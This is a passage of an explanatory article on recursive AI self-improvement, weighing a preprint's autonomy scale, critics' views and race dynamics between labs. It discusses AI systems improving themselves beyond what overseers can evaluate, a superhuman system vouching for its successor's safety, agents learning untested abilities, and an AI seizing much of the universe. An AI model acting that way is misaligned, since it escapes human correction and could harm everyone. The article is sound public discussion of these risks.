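The preprint treats Level 5 as a goal, provided people set the bounds. The best argument for this position is that handmade improvement procedures limit what AI can do. Engineers had to adapt the Darwin Gödel Machine to each new field, while Hyperagents adapted itself and did about as well. A system that could adapt itself reliably might help in fields with too few specialists to build an improvement procedure by hand.

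The bounds people set protect them only if they can evaluate what they are approving. Conitzer compares the problem to that of a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, he doubts that engineers would challenge a superhuman system that rated its even more capable successor as safe.

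Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, sees self-improvement as both a path to general intelligence and a source of new risks. People cannot write a training procedure for every task in advance, so a general system would probably need to find out what it lacks and learn it. The same ability may also lead it to learn things that its developers never planned for or tested.

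Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, proposed a different goal in December 2025. They want developers to build AI that gets better at doing research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, so that the AI and the people both improve. They argue that this would be faster and safer than pursuing full autonomy. *TasteVal* gives their argument some support, since the model used less computing time than the experts, while the best experts were more careful about what counted as a result. Experts working with the model might well do better than either alone, although the experiment did not test this.

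Joint improvement by people and AI would rank low on the preprint's scale even if it produced the best research, because people would keep many of the decisions. It may also be hard to maintain. Once people become the slowest part of the loop, a company can gain speed by removing them, at least until the mistakes they used to catch outweigh the time saved.

Some critics reject the goal altogether. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list conditions for going ahead with RSI. One person withdrew because he could imagine no reasonable list. The others' conditions ranged from fixing security holes to stopping an AI from taking over much of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed so widely because some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, some an AI that ran factories and robots, and some an AI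 whose thinking people could no longer follow. He wants a clearer idea of which outcome is likely before anyone starts.

A common reply is that AI could do the safety research as well. Conitzer welcomes some help of this kind, but he argues that if AI took over all of the research, people would still have to align that AI. It would be the last system people aligned themselves, so any mistake in aligning it would affect everything that followed.

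Salvaggio doubts that there is a coherent "self" to improve. Today's agents are mostly many copies of one trained model, and he argues that without varied input they will converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own speaker. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed. The study is good evidence against leaving current agents to do research alone, but weaker evidence against acceleration, because METR measured a whole company, where people can supply variety and abandon failed approaches.

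Even a company that accepted the critics' case might not stop alone. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. Some people at the FAR.AI event saw this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Others disputed the comparison. Whether it fits depends on how dangerous RSI is to the company that starts it. Suppose that, compared with waiting, a company values success at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If its rivals hold back, starting is the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in eleven. Above that, the company would rather wait, as long as it trusts its rivals to wait too.

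That kind of trust requires a limit that outsiders can check. A ban on structural Level 5 might be enforceable if inspectors had access to a company's logs. But the ban would not slow a company whose staff choose every change and leave the rest of the work to AI.
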